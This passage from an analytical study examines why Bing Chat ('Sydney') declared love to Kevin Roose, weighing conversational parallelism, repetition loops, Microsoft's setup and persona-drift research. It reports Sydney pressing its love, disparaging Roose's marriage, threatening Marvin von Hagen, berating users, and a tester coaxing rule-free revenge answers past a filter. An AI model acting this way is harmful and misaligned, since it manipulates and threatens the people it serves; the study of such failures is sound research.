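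Du Bois and Giora (2014), in *From cognitive-functional linguistics to dialogic syntax*, give an example from a recorded conversation. Dan asks, "I'm not smart?" and Jennifer answers, "You're stupid." She repeats none of his words exactly, but her sentence matches his piece by piece. She uses the match to insult him, which shows that parallel sentences need not agree with each other.

Turn 49, where Roose raised the subject of love-bombing, is a longer case. The chatbot's reply follows his message almost clause by clause.

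| Frame, held constant | Focus in Roose's message | Focus in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "part of me thinks that you're trying to…" | "manipulate me" | "understand me" |
| "by…" | "declaring your love for me" | "asking me questions about my love for you" |
| "out of…" | "nowhere" | "curiosity" |
| "something called…" | "love-bombing" | "love-learning" |
| "do you have an ulterior motive?" | The chatbot's motive | Roose's motive |

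Roose had accused the chatbot of manipulating him. In its reply, the chatbot reused the sentence that carried the accusation to describe something harmless that Roose was doing. It kept the wording of the last question, but "you" now meant him. The chatbot adopted his phrasing but rejected his claim. It had done the same on a smaller scale in turn 48, when it told him that it had to be honest too and that this was "pretty normal".

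The chatbot sometimes copied Roose's phrasing even when the result didn't make sense. Roose wrote that he didn't exactly trust the chatbot *because* part of him suspected manipulation. The chatbot kept the "because" and wrote that it was sorry he didn't trust it because part of it thought he was trying to understand it, which doesn't explain his distrust. A person reversing an accusation would normally change the logic as well as the nouns.

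Contrastive parallelism is also probably not specific to romantic talk. The chatbot was already turning Roose's sentences around in turn 18, well before the declaration, and did so most fiercely in the quarrel. In turn 59, after he asked for search mode, it used a parallel for a gardening query, beginning its reply by saying that it could switch back and that he "could really use some help buying a new rake?" Du Bois and Giora also describe research by Geert Brône and Elisabeth Zima on Austrian parliamentary debates and political talk shows, where speakers pick up a structure from one another and use it routinely for the length of the argument. The parallelism describes how the chatbot built its replies, but does not by itself show that it was following the habits of intimate talk.

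### Talk without a plot

Roine and colleagues explain the step from "i like you" to "I'm in love with you" with a masterplot that casts a machine and a user as lovers. The explanation from Jones and colleagues requires only a kind of talk and the move expected next in it. Roland Barthes's *A Lover's Discourse* (1977) rests on a similar distinction. It arranges things that lovers say and think, such as their thoughts while waiting for a telephone call, in alphabetical order so that nobody will read them as a love story.

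In a story, Roose's refusals would be obstacles that should lead to something, whereas in intimate talk they only mean that the speaker has not had the expected reply. Someone who says "I love you" and hears "i believe you!" can simply try again. This fits a conversation in which Sydney kept declaring its love and the situation hardly developed. It also explains the missing ending, because lovers' talk has no set ending.

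This view can also explain the exchange about the rake. People ask about favourite films to get to know each other, while a request for help buying something belongs to a different kind of talk, in which people expect advice.

### The attack on the marriage

Jones and colleagues do not discuss what the chatbot said about Roose's marriage, and their approach does not explain it well. When someone who has just received a declaration of love says "i'm married!", the polite response is an apology. When someone mentions a lovely dinner, the preferred response is to agree, usually with a little more enthusiasm, and people tend to accept that a speaker knows best about their own evening. The chatbot called the dinner boring, without the hesitation or softening Roose had used when he called its love weird.

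Parallelism still describes the form of turn 54. The chatbot repeated Roose's "actually", his "happily married" and his Valentine's dinner, but it negated "happily married" and changed "lovely" to "boring". Parallelism doesn't explain why the new word was hostile, since "delicious" would also have fit the sentence.

A defender of this view could answer that expectations change once people are arguing. The linguist Helga Kotthoff found in 1993 that speakers in a dispute expect each other to defend their positions, and that giving way too quickly can seem strange. Roose and Sydney had been disagreeing since turn 47, so by turn 54 a flat contradiction may have been the expected move. This extension is reasonable, but it requires treating the reply in turn 54 as both a quarrel and lovers' talk, since Sydney goes on to say in it that it loves him. If an analyst can choose the kind of talk after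 seeing the reply, almost any reply will count as expected.

Jones and colleagues call their account of the cause "conjectural" because they could not inspect the model. They use the conversation to argue for a new field, cultural interpretability, in which anthropologists and computer scientists would study how models internally represent the links between language and culture. Such a study of Bing Chat might look for a sign inside the model that it represented a declaration of love as unanswered, and check whether that sign grew stronger each time Roose changed the subject.

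## The view that Microsoft's setup and a long session produced it

The day after the conversation, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It says that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two causes, neither of which involves love stories or lovers' talk. Very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the tone of the questions.

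The post is about long sessions in general. It mentions "a few 2 hour chat sessions" without singling one out, and according to GeekWire it was published on Wednesday night, before Roose's column appeared. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, came closest to giving a company explanation of Roose's session when Roose interviewed him that same Wednesday. Besides his remark about a "hallucinatory path", Scott suggested that the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

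Of the two causes Microsoft gave, the chatbot's tendency to reflect its user's tone fits this conversation less well. Dan Sinker, a writer whom Willison quotes, combined this tendency with the length of the chat. He argued that a bot that remembers only the recent conversation reflects its user, so a long chat becomes "a hall of mirrors" in which a testy user gets a testy bot. But Roose was patient and apologetic during the quarrel, when the chatbot was testy, and from turn 47 he was sceptical and uneasy while it was rapturous.

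The length of the session is the more promising cause, though it is hard to separate from the subject of the conversation. Microsoft's threshold was 15 questions, and Roose's fifteenth message was about the shadow self.

### How a phrase makes itself likelier

Since the chatbot's own replies are part of its context, a phrase that it has used twice becomes likelier a third time.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect. One of their examples is the sentence "I love oranges." They compared two probabilities:

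- P("oranges" | "I love")
- P("oranges" | "I love oranges. I love")

The second is higher because the model's context already includes what followed "I love" last time. Xu and colleagues suspect that models learn a shortcut of finding an earlier passage that matches the latest words and copying whatever came next.

Xu and colleagues tested a model with 750 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, plus 1,000 strings of random tokens, and fed each one to the model 100 times in a row. More than 90% of the tokens were more likely the second time than the first. The average probability then kept rising with nearly every repetition until it levelled off. It rose faster for ordinary sentences, which were fairly likely from the start, than for random strings. People rarely repeat sentences this way, and in the Wikipedia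 text used for the study, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

That model was small even for 2022, but larger models show the effect too. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested two families of models, one ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and found that repeating a sentence ten times made it significantly more likely in every model. It also found that the loop can start when only a single token repeats. This matters because Sydney seldom repeated a whole paragraph exactly, but usually kept a sentence's structure and changed a word or two.

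None of these experiments involved a chatbot in conversation, and Bing's model was almost certainly much larger than any of the models tested. They show that language models normally tend to fall into loops of this kind, but whether Bing Chat was in one has to be judged from the transcript.

### Sixteen refrains

In the transcript that accompanies Roose's column, 16 replies end with "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" One comes before the declaration (turn 41), one is the declaration itself (turn 44), and 14 come after it (turns 46 to 58, and turn 61). McGregor's copy also has 16, but it puts one at turn 24 and omits the one at turn 61. The copy is probably wrong in both places, because Roose's column quotes the three questions as the end of the final exchange.

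The refrain developed from a habit unrelated to love. The table shows how the chatbot ended its replies from turn 32 onwards, except for turn 39, where the filter removed the answer.

| Turns | What the closing questions asked |
|---|---|
| 32 to 34 | Whether Roose had questions about the trainers and wanted to know more |
| 35 to 38 | Three questions about the topic, such as whether the trainers' secrecy was fair, right and enough |
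| 40 | Whether he understood, agreed with and liked the safety override |
| 41 | Whether he believed, trusted and liked the chatbot |
| 42 and 43 | Three questions leading up to the secret |
| 44 | Whether he believed, trusted and liked the chatbot |
| 45 | Whether he understood, agreed with and liked the chatbot |
| 46 to 58 | Whether he believed, trusted and liked the chatbot, every time |
| 59 and 60 | A single question, about rakes and then about another topic |
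| 61 | Whether he believed, trusted and liked the chatbot |

By turn 41 the chatbot had been ending its messages with three parallel questions for some time, and only the wording was still changing. Turn 45 looks like a mix of turns 40 and 41, and the wording stayed the same after that.

The refrain also had a regular cue. In all 15 cases up to turn 58, the sentence just before it begins with "That's", as in "That's my secret" or "That's what kind of movies I like". This is close to the situation Xu and colleagues measured, with "That's" in place of "I love" and the three questions in place of "oranges".

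Bing's choice of emoji also became fixed. A flushed face with wide eyes first ended a reply in turn 16, after the monologue about the shadow self. It ended all 18 replies from turn 41 to turn 58, whatever their mood, and appeared again in turn 61.

The chained "because" clauses appeared last, in turn 53, when the chatbot began writing paragraphs in which each sentence picked up the end of the previous one and added another reason. It used "because" 13 times in that reply, 24 times in turn 54 and 16 times in turn 55. It did not use the word in turn 56, which was about movies, but used it 12 times in turn 57 and 28 times in turn 58.

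Turn 58 is the best evidence for the loop. Roose had asked about programming languages, and the chatbot wrote that C++ is fast because it is powerful, powerful because it is complex, and complex "because it is me". The chatbot was still using this sentence pattern when neither flirtation nor a story gave it a reason to.

The attack on the marriage looks less personal because Bing later used the same form to dismiss science fiction films. In turn 53, its chain of reasons about Roose's spouse ended with "is not me". In turn 57, it said the films were unrealistic because they were impossible, impossible because they were untrue, and untrue because they "are not me". But the reply about the marriage came first and set the pattern, so the loop cannot explain why that reply was hostile.

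### Getting out of the loop

An earlier, harmless loop broke easily. Bing ended turns 32 to 34 by asking, in almost the same words, whether Roose had questions about the trainers and wanted to know more, but it stopped when he asked about their real names. The later refrain had already ended six replies when Roose first tried to leave the subject of love, in turn 50, and it continued after that. This is what one would expect if each repetition makes another more likely, although these are only two cases.

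The loop view also has its own explanation of the rake reply. In turn 59, the chatbot says it had searched the web, so its context had just received a block of text about handles and tines, and most of the reply reads like a paraphrase of that text. The replies about movies and programming languages show no sign of a search, so the model had little recent text except its own declarations.

The refrain returned two replies later. If the system had kept the whole conversation, 15 earlier copies of the refrain were still in the context. Roose had also just invited the chatbot to return to the subject.

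### The prompt, the tuning and the sampling

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbot was repetitive from early on. In turn 10, five turns before Microsoft's threshold, it used "I would feel" in five consecutive sentences about the Northern Lights.

Milička and Bednářová describe Sydney as something of an accident. They attribute the character to a long, strange system prompt and, less confidently, to imperfect instruction-tuning and a badly chosen sampling method (the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities). They think the sampling method probably caused the strings of nearly identical phrases.

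The research on repetition makes this plausible. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token, so once a phrase becomes the most likely continuation, the model keeps choosing it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model using greedy decoding wrote that the South Crater lies on the edge of the northern highlands, then repeated the sentence again and again. Random sampling weakens the loop because an occasional unlikely word breaks the pattern. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) likewise found a marked effect under greedy decoding and a much weaker one under random sampling.

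Sydney's replies do not look like pure greedy decoding, because it changed a word in most repetitions and every reply came to an end. A setting between the two extremes would fit better, but Microsoft has not published the one it used. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, the executive then in charge of Bing, as writing that the chatbot tries to produce "the highest probability continuation", which literally describes greedy decoding. But Parakhin was explaining why the chatbot made things up, and was probably not describing its settings.

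The hidden prompt may also have encouraged repetition. Of the 38 rules in McGregor's copy, 29 begin with "Sydney" or "Sydney's", so every conversation started with a long list of short sentences, most of which opened the same way. Nobody has tested whether this affected the replies.

The content of the prompt had a clearer effect. It included a name for the model and a rule to keep it secret, and without that rule there would have been no secret identity to confess. It also called for engaging replies, and ending a reply by asking how the user feels is one way to be engaging. But other testers' sessions presumably started from much the same instructions, and most of those testers were asking about sports scores or holidays. The prompt contributed details to the confession but did not determine that the model would make one.

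A report from before the launch supports the idea that the character came from Microsoft's setup. On 23 November 2022 a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Milička and Bednářová treat the exchange as a classic example of Sydney's parallel phrases. So the style and the strong feelings that came with it, in this case contempt, probably existed almost three months before Roose asked about Jung.

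### Accounts from inside Microsoft

In the weeks after the launch, Parakhin discussed the problem on Twitter in more detail than the company's blog did. He wrote that most people used the chatbot for one to three turns, and that his team had only recently discovered how it drifted in long conversations. He blamed a fault in how the system tagged messages, which meant the model mixed up "who said what" and then continued the pattern, so an argument led to more argument.

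Roose's transcript shows little sign of that confusion. When the chatbot repeated his sentences, it nearly always swapped "you" and "I" correctly, as in "What kinds of programming languages do I know?" Another of Parakhin's remarks fits the transcript much better. He wrote that the main problem was that people switched topics and the model tried to continue the previous conversation. He said that a second call to a model could detect such a change, but that Microsoft was short of computing capacity. Turns 50 to 58 are a good example of the problem.

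Much less is certain about the training. ChatGPT's developers had trained it on people's ratings of its answers, and raters presumably mark down a reply that says the same thing six times. If Microsoft had skipped this step, or done little of it, that would help to explain why Bing Chat fell into loops that ChatGPT mostly avoided. Some outside observers concluded that it had, but the public evidence is mixed:

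- At the launch Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI work on the new model, described fine-tuning with OpenAI and a simulator in which the model played a hostile user in thousands of conversations. She did not mention human ratings.
- On 1 March 2023 Parakhin wrote that Bing's new modes used models with different fine-tuning and different training on human feedback. That was two weeks after Roose's conversation.
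- The New Yorker later reported that hundreds of workers had compared pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, without making clear whether this happened before the launch.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing to release the model without more training, and had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the model was under-trained, but the warning does not show which training step was missing. The full prompt is also unknown. Parakhin said that the real one would have contained sample exchanges, which the leaked versions lack. If those samples were full of emojis and eager questions, they would explain a good deal about Sydney's manner.

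### The session limits

Microsoft acted on its diagnosis within three days of the conversation. On Friday, 17 February, it capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023). A second post in the series, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat, explained that after five turns the user would have to start a new topic with a cleared context, so that the model "won't get confused". It added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Roose's conversation was in that group, since he alone sent 61 messages.

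Search Engine Land reported five days later that Microsoft had raised the cap from five turns per session to six and the daily limit to 60, and planned to allow 100 per day. Microsoft then added a turn counter and a choice of tones from "Precise" to "Creative". Parakhin called the cap the fastest solution, though not the best.

Under the first cap, Roose's session would have ended just after the chatbot refused to show him its rules. His 44th message would have come in a ninth session, when the chatbot's context held only the three previous turns and nothing from the earlier exchanges about the shadow self, the quarrel or the trainers. A declaration of love would probably have been less likely then.

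This doesn't prove that length was the cause, because the cap would also have prevented the behavior under the other explanations. Five turns are too few for a plot to develop, for a reporter to coax out a hidden self after several refusals, or for two speakers to become confidants. The limits show that Microsoft believed its explanation, or at least had no quicker remedy.

The other long sessions would be a better test. If length and a repetitive model were enough, many of the conversations in that 1% should have ended in some fixation, and the users' topics should have had little effect on what the fixation was. Microsoft had those conversations, but it did not say in its posts how many went wrong or in what way.

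### Why love was the thing repeated

A loop can only repeat text that is already in the conversation. The refrain began in turn 41, at the end of an answer about hacking. The model could as easily have become stuck on hacking, which it had discussed in three of its last four replies. It could also have kept complaining about its trainers. The first "I'm in love with you" came three turns later, and the model had nothing to copy it from because neither side had written that sentence before.

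The repetition research may partly explain why love lasted for the rest of the conversation while the earlier subjects faded. Xu and colleagues found that the more likely a sentence is at first, the more strongly repetition reinforces it, and few sentences are as common in human writing as "I love you". Once the chatbot had written that, it may have been more likely to repeat it than a remark about hacking into any system on the internet. The research doesn't explain the first declaration, which must have become likely for another reason, such as a familiar story, Roose's request for a secret or the friendly exchange just before it.

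## Would it have happened without the shadow self?

Roose asked about the shadow self 29 turns before the chatbot said it loved him. His question may have been necessary for the declaration, may have made it more likely, or may have made no difference. If it was necessary, Bing Chat should never have declared its love to a tester who had asked nothing similar. If it only made the declaration more likely, Bing Chat should have made such declarations without a similar question too, but less often. Other people's conversations from the same month allow a rough comparison, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

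### Strong feelings without Jung

Bing Chat also expressed strong feelings without being asked about Jung. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected several examples the day before the Times published Roose's transcript. In one, the Reddit user Curious_Evolver asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and the film was not out yet. When the user kept correcting it, the chatbot called them "wrong, confused, and rude" and asked for an apology.

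Another Reddit user, yaosio, asked the chatbot to recall their previous session, and it produced an empty box. When yaosio asked how it felt about not remembering, it said it was sad and scared. It answered the next message, which was only the fifth, by asking, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Sydney made much the same complaint to Roose in turn 45, when it said it did not want to be Bing.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published Bing Chat's rules, asked the chatbot in a single message for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. It replied that its rules were more important, and that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

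None of these users mentioned a hidden self, but each reaction suited the situation the user had created: an argument produced anger, a lost memory produced sadness, and a question about harm produced a threat. The session in which the chatbot compared the reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler also fits this pattern. WHYY reported that it began with the chatbot complaining about press coverage, and *Microsoft hits the publicity jackpot with unhinged Bing* (Bicheno, 2023) says it escalated from there. By the same logic, a declaration of love would need to follow a warm exchange, as it did in Roose's conversation.

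### Two hours with Venom and Riley

The closest comparison is a roughly two-hour session that the technology analyst Ben Thompson described that week in his newsletter, Stratechery. He had been trying to reproduce other people's strange conversations by reusing their prompts, which he said "never seems to work". He wondered whether Bing was learning or Microsoft was updating it.

Chance could also explain Thompson's failures. If the prompts produce a strange reply one time in ten, someone who tries them five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing strange. Testers who share a screenshot of a reply may also leave out earlier messages that helped produce it. Thompson's experience therefore suggests that the prompts did not reliably produce the behaviour, but they may still have contributed to it.

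Thompson had more success when he improvised. He asked Bing Chat to pretend to be Sydney without any rules and say how it would take revenge on von Hagen. A filter deleted the answer, and the chatbot refused to repeat it. In a new session, he sympathised with Sydney, then asked what an AI that was its opposite would do to Kevin Liu, who had revealed the name Sydney. Sydney named this AI Venom and suggested, among other things, that Venom might say Liu had a secret crush. Later it introduced Riley, who said that Sydney felt constrained by its rules but Riley had much more freedom.

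An AI that is Sydney's opposite is very close to a shadow self. Thompson also talked to Sydney sympathetically in a long session. Sydney told him in one conversation that it was his friend and partner, but he reports no declaration of love. His last exchange ended in a quarrel after he called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise. Sydney said it would block, report and forget him.

A dark alter ego and two hours of conversation were therefore not enough on their own to produce a declaration of love. However, Thompson had attributed the dark wishes to a different AI, while Roose asked Sydney about its own. Thompson also does not report asking Sydney for a secret.

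### How good the evidence is

| Tester | What came before | Feeling the chatbot expressed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious_Evolver | An argument about the date | Anger | Screenshots from a pseudonymous user |
| yaosio | A question about lost memories | Sadness and fear | Screenshots from a pseudonymous user |
| Marvin von Hagen | A question about rules and harm | A threat | Screenshots under his own name |
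| Matt O'Brien | Complaints about press coverage | Hostility | News reports |
| Ben Thompson | Sympathy and an "opposite" AI | Friendship, later anger | Screenshots and a partial screen recording |
| Kevin Roose | The shadow self, a quarrel and a secret | Love | Full transcript |

The two Reddit sessions are the least certain, because anyone can fake a screenshot. Willison thought both looked too weird to be real, but he was fairly confident they were real because they resembled other strange replies and Curious_Evolver's comment history looked genuine. The resemblance is weak evidence, since a forger would imitate the same style. But von Hagen and Thompson also saw the chatbot become emotional without being asked about Jung's shadow self, so the conclusion that it could do so does not depend on Reddit.

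News reports made declarations of love sound common. The introduction to *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023) described the chatbot as "professing love to some users", and the report then turned to O'Brien, whom the chatbot had insulted. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) also referred to love for "its users", but Roose's is the only such conversation in the article. Roose's column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), mentioned other testers who had argued with the chatbot or been threatened by it.

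These accounts contain one documented declaration of love, and it came after the shadow-self question. This is consistent with the question being necessary, but also with declarations being rare. The comparison sessions are not a random sample, because people shared conversations that were funny or alarming, and some users who received a declaration of love might have preferred not to post it.

### The Assistant Axis

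Researchers can study more systematically which kinds of message make a chatbot leave its usual character, a change they call persona drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift inside three open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each. A model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged how fully each reply took on the role, and the researchers discarded replies that did not take it on.

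As a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Lu and colleagues took the activations from a middle layer and averaged them over the replies for each role. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved as its normal self. They then subtracted one average from the other:

Assistant Axis = average for the normal assistant − average over all the fully played roles

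The result is a direction in the space of activations. Lu and colleagues measure how far a reply's activations point in that direction. A high value means the model is working much as it does when it acts as an ordinary assistant, and a low value means it is working more as it does when it plays a character.

To check that this direction affects behaviour, they pushed the activations along it while the models were writing. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

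For Gemma, the five traits least like the normal assistant were poetic, petty, zealous, romantic and disorganized, which is a fair description of Sydney. "Romantic" was not in the top five for either of the other two models, so drifting models probably don't become romantic as a general rule.

### What made the models drift

Lu and colleagues then ran conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects, with 100 conversations for each subject in each setup. Three other models took turns playing the user. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted away when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI.

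To find out which messages were responsible, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages for each model into numbers representing their meaning, then used these to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

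Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. If Bing Chat worked the same way, the question in turn 15 would have mainly affected the reply in that turn and had little direct effect 29 turns later.

There are two reasons for caution. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that users tend to stay on a subject, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. They also predicted each position from the message alone, without including the model's previous position, so the result does not show how much the earlier conversation would have added.

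Bing Chat also seems to have been harder to bring back than these models. In one test conversation, Qwen played a broker who sold inside information. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, it returned to the assistant range and refused the next harmful request about half the time. Roose's questions about films and programming languages did not bring Bing Chat back, but his question about a rake did. Thompson had noticed that a search was especially likely to turn Sydney back into Bing, because the chatbot seemed to give most weight to its latest answer.

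### Roose's messages in the same categories

Lu and colleagues also grouped the messages by meaning and described the groups that came before the highest and lowest positions. The table applies their categories to Roose's messages. Sorting them is a matter of judgement, and many, such as "yes!", fit no category.

| Kind of message | Effect on the three models | Roose's closest messages |
|---|---|---|
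| Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings | Drift | Turns 26, 38, 40, 45 and 49 |
| Asking what its inner experience is like | Drift | Turns 6 to 12, 15, 18, 25, 36, 46 and 50 |
| Asking for a particular voice | Drift | Turns 16, 17, 21 and 24 |
| Disclosing vulnerable emotions | Drift | Turn 29, weakly |
| Bounded tasks and practical advice | Stays an assistant | Turn 59 |
| Technical questions | Stays an assistant | Turns 39 and 58, in part |

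Roose was asking the kind of questions associated with drift well before he mentioned Jung. In every message from turn 6 to turn 12, he asked what the chatbot felt, wished for or worried about. The affectionate offer came soon after, in turn 14. He kept asking such questions after he dropped the shadow self, including how the trainers' secrecy felt (turn 36) and, when the filter deleted an answer, what had just happened (turn 40).

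If these categories apply to Bing Chat, the shadow-self question was one of many that pushed the chatbot away from its usual character, and the others would have been more than enough without it. The strongest push probably came in turn 16, when Roose asked the chatbot to describe its inner life in an "unfiltered" voice, which combines two of the categories. He could have made that request without bringing up Jung, but the shadow self gave him an obvious way to make it.

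The two technical questions are only partial matches because both were about the chatbot itself. In turn 39 Roose asked how it would hack into systems, and in turn 58 he asked which programming languages it knew. His request about the rake was the only practical task he set all evening.

A model's distance from the assistant persona does not determine which other character it will become. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. So the study can help explain why Bing Chat stopped behaving like a search assistant, but not why it declared its love for Roose.

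Their case studies come a little closer to love. In one, a simulated user became increasingly attached to Llama, which eventually replied, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." In another, Qwen told a user who was withdrawing from other people that it would be with them forever. Sydney said something similar in turn 46, when it called Roose the first person who had ever listened to it. Neither case study involved a shadow self, but these users had expressed attachment or loneliness, while Roose had expressed only trust and liking.

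All of this evidence comes from other models. None of the three is a frontier model, and Lu and colleagues note that their simulated users probably do not behave quite like people. Bing Chat also had a long system prompt, while the models in these conversations had none.

### Why a rerun would not settle it

Testers had hardly any time to resend Roose's messages to Bing Chat without the shadow self, because a day after the transcript appeared in February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Later that month, Bing Chat began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings, according to Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*. Roose told the podcast host Derek Thompson (2023) that the chatbot would no longer discuss its rules or limitations either.

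Today's models have a different problem, which is that they were trained on text about Sydney. Milička and Bednářová collected fables that show how far Sydney's character has spread. Each fable had to carry a hidden meaning about one of six subjects, including the coexistence of humans and AI and the model's own "situation".

The original Bing prompt did not bring back the Sydney character. Under that prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fables. Yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet imitated Sydney's repetitive style when its only instruction was "You are Sydney". Newer models do not have the sampling fault that probably caused this style in 2023, so they have apparently learned it as part of Sydney's character.

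Models have also learned about Roose. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes how chatbots with no connection to Bing became hostile to him after his article. Meta's Llama 3 accused him of manipulating Sydney with flattery and sympathy, and ended its response with "I hate Kevin Roose". Researchers suspect that the models' training data included discussions of the affair.

The chatbots' hostile replies could be fairly direct echoes of published text. Krueger and Osler doubt that the chatbots were repeating human critics because, they say, people had not accused Roose of manipulation or sensationalism. But Pirate Wires had accused him of wanting a terrifying story, and Sydney itself called him manipulative in turn 27.

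A model trained on the transcript might declare its love because it has learned what follows Roose's messages, or it might refuse because its developers trained it not to behave like Sydney. Neither result would show how the shadow-self question would affect a model trained without any text about Sydney. The same doubt applies to the study by Lu and colleagues, since all three of its models came out after February 2023 and one belongs to the Llama 3 family.

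An older model would be better, but Milička and Bednářová say that even GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 cannot recreate the original Sydney with the original prompt.

### Branching the conversation

Microsoft or OpenAI could settle the question if they have kept the original model. They would also need to restore its system prompt, sampling settings and filter, and supply search results from February 2023. The old results matter because the chatbot searched the web when Roose asked about the shadow self, and a search today could return articles about this conversation.

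They could then load the transcript up to a chosen turn, change Roose's next message, and generate many continuations. Four turns are especially useful for this.

| Turn | What Roose did | What he does instead | What fewer declarations would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Asked about the shadow self | Asks about favourite employees, as he later did in turn 31 | The shadow self or the quarrel that followed helped to cause the love |
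| 27 | Asked the chatbot "as a friend" to continue | Agrees to change the subject, and asks about employees | The quarrel and the reconciliation helped |
| 42 | Said he trusted and liked the chatbot | Thanks it for its answer | His expression of liking helped |
| 43 | Asked for a secret it had told nobody | Lets it ask him a question | The request for a secret helped |

Comparing the branches at turns 15 and 27 would help separate the effect of the shadow self from that of the quarrel. Both branches skip the quarrel, but only the one at turn 15 skips the questions about dark wishes. If declarations of love became rare in the turn 15 branch but stayed common in the turn 27 branch, the shadow self would be the more likely cause.

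Roose's later messages would not always make sense after such a change. For example, he could not ask to hear a secret that the chatbot never offered. Somebody would have to play Roose in both the changed and unchanged versions, following the same fixed instructions about how friendly to be, so that the comparison was fair. When Lu and colleagues replayed conversations to test a method of preventing drift, they reused the original user messages word for word and found that this did not disrupt the flow much. But they had altered the model's behaviour without removing an entire topic.

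The researchers would count the share of replays in which the chatbot declared its love, without knowing which version each came from. Suppose it did so in 30% of replays with the shadow-self question and 10% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there were none, they would need this many replays of each version:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

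The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.84 to the 80% chance, and 0.2 is the average of the two rates. Testing all four branches against the original would take five versions, or 310 replays. Because making four comparisons increases the risk of a false positive, a careful team would use a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 88 per version and 440 in total. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more replays, such as about 294 per version to distinguish 30% from 20%.

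The unchanged version would be informative by itself, because nobody knows how often Roose's exact messages would lead to a declaration of love. His transcript is a single run, which is statistically compatible with any rate from about 2.5% upwards. If the unchanged version produced a declaration in 90% of replays, the branches could show which of his messages mattered. If it did so in only 3%, most people who sent the same messages would not have received one, with or without the shadow self.

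## Did it follow a plot, or only keep up a tone?

In 1927 the novelist E. M. Forster defined a plot as events linked by cause. "The king died and then the queen died" becomes a plot if the queen dies of grief. By contrast, a speaker can keep up a tone, such as pleading or flirting, on any subject. Bing Chat's declaration of love in turn 44 could be part of a plot or just a tone, so the evidence has to come from the replies after it.

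If the model was following a plot, those replies should contain new events, some of them unprompted by Roose, and later replies should build on earlier ones. If it was only keeping up a tone, they should turn whatever he typed into a remark about love, and reordering many of them should make little noticeable difference.

### After the declaration

Very little happened between turns 45 and 58. The chatbot did not propose a meeting, reveal a second secret or warn Roose that the Bing team might be reading. Its largest unprompted claim came in turn 48, when Roose called the situation weird and it replied that they were in love. This would be a turning point in a story, but in its next reply the chatbot said it wanted nothing from him "but love", as if it did not have his love yet. It said again in turns 51, 53, 54 and 55 that he loved it, then stopped when he asked about films and programming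 languages.

Other parts of the story disappeared too. In turn 45 the chatbot blamed OpenAI and Microsoft for making it pretend to be Bing, but it never named either company again. It treated Roose's spouse as a rival in turns 53 and 54 and then stopped mentioning the spouse, whereas a novelist who had just introduced a rival would probably give that character a role in the plot. In turn 58 it said it did not know how to express love, which would suit a shy lover at the beginning of a story, but it had already been expressing love for fourteen turns.

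Forster's distinction depends on causes. From turn 53 the replies are full of the word "because", but the reasons they give are circular and none of them is an event. Roose loves Sydney because Sydney loves him, Sydney loves him because it knows him, and it knows him because "I am me".

Whenever Roose raised another subject, the chatbot usually took something from his message and led it back to love.

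| Turn | What Roose raised | How the reply reached love |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | How it felt about its new responsibilities | It felt something only about him |
| 52 | A change of topic | It wanted to talk about him, then about "us", then about love |
| 56 | Movies | It liked romantic movies, then movies that made it love him |
| 57 | Its favourite science fiction film | It disliked such films because they were not about the two of them |
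| 58 | Programming languages | The language it did not know was the language of love |

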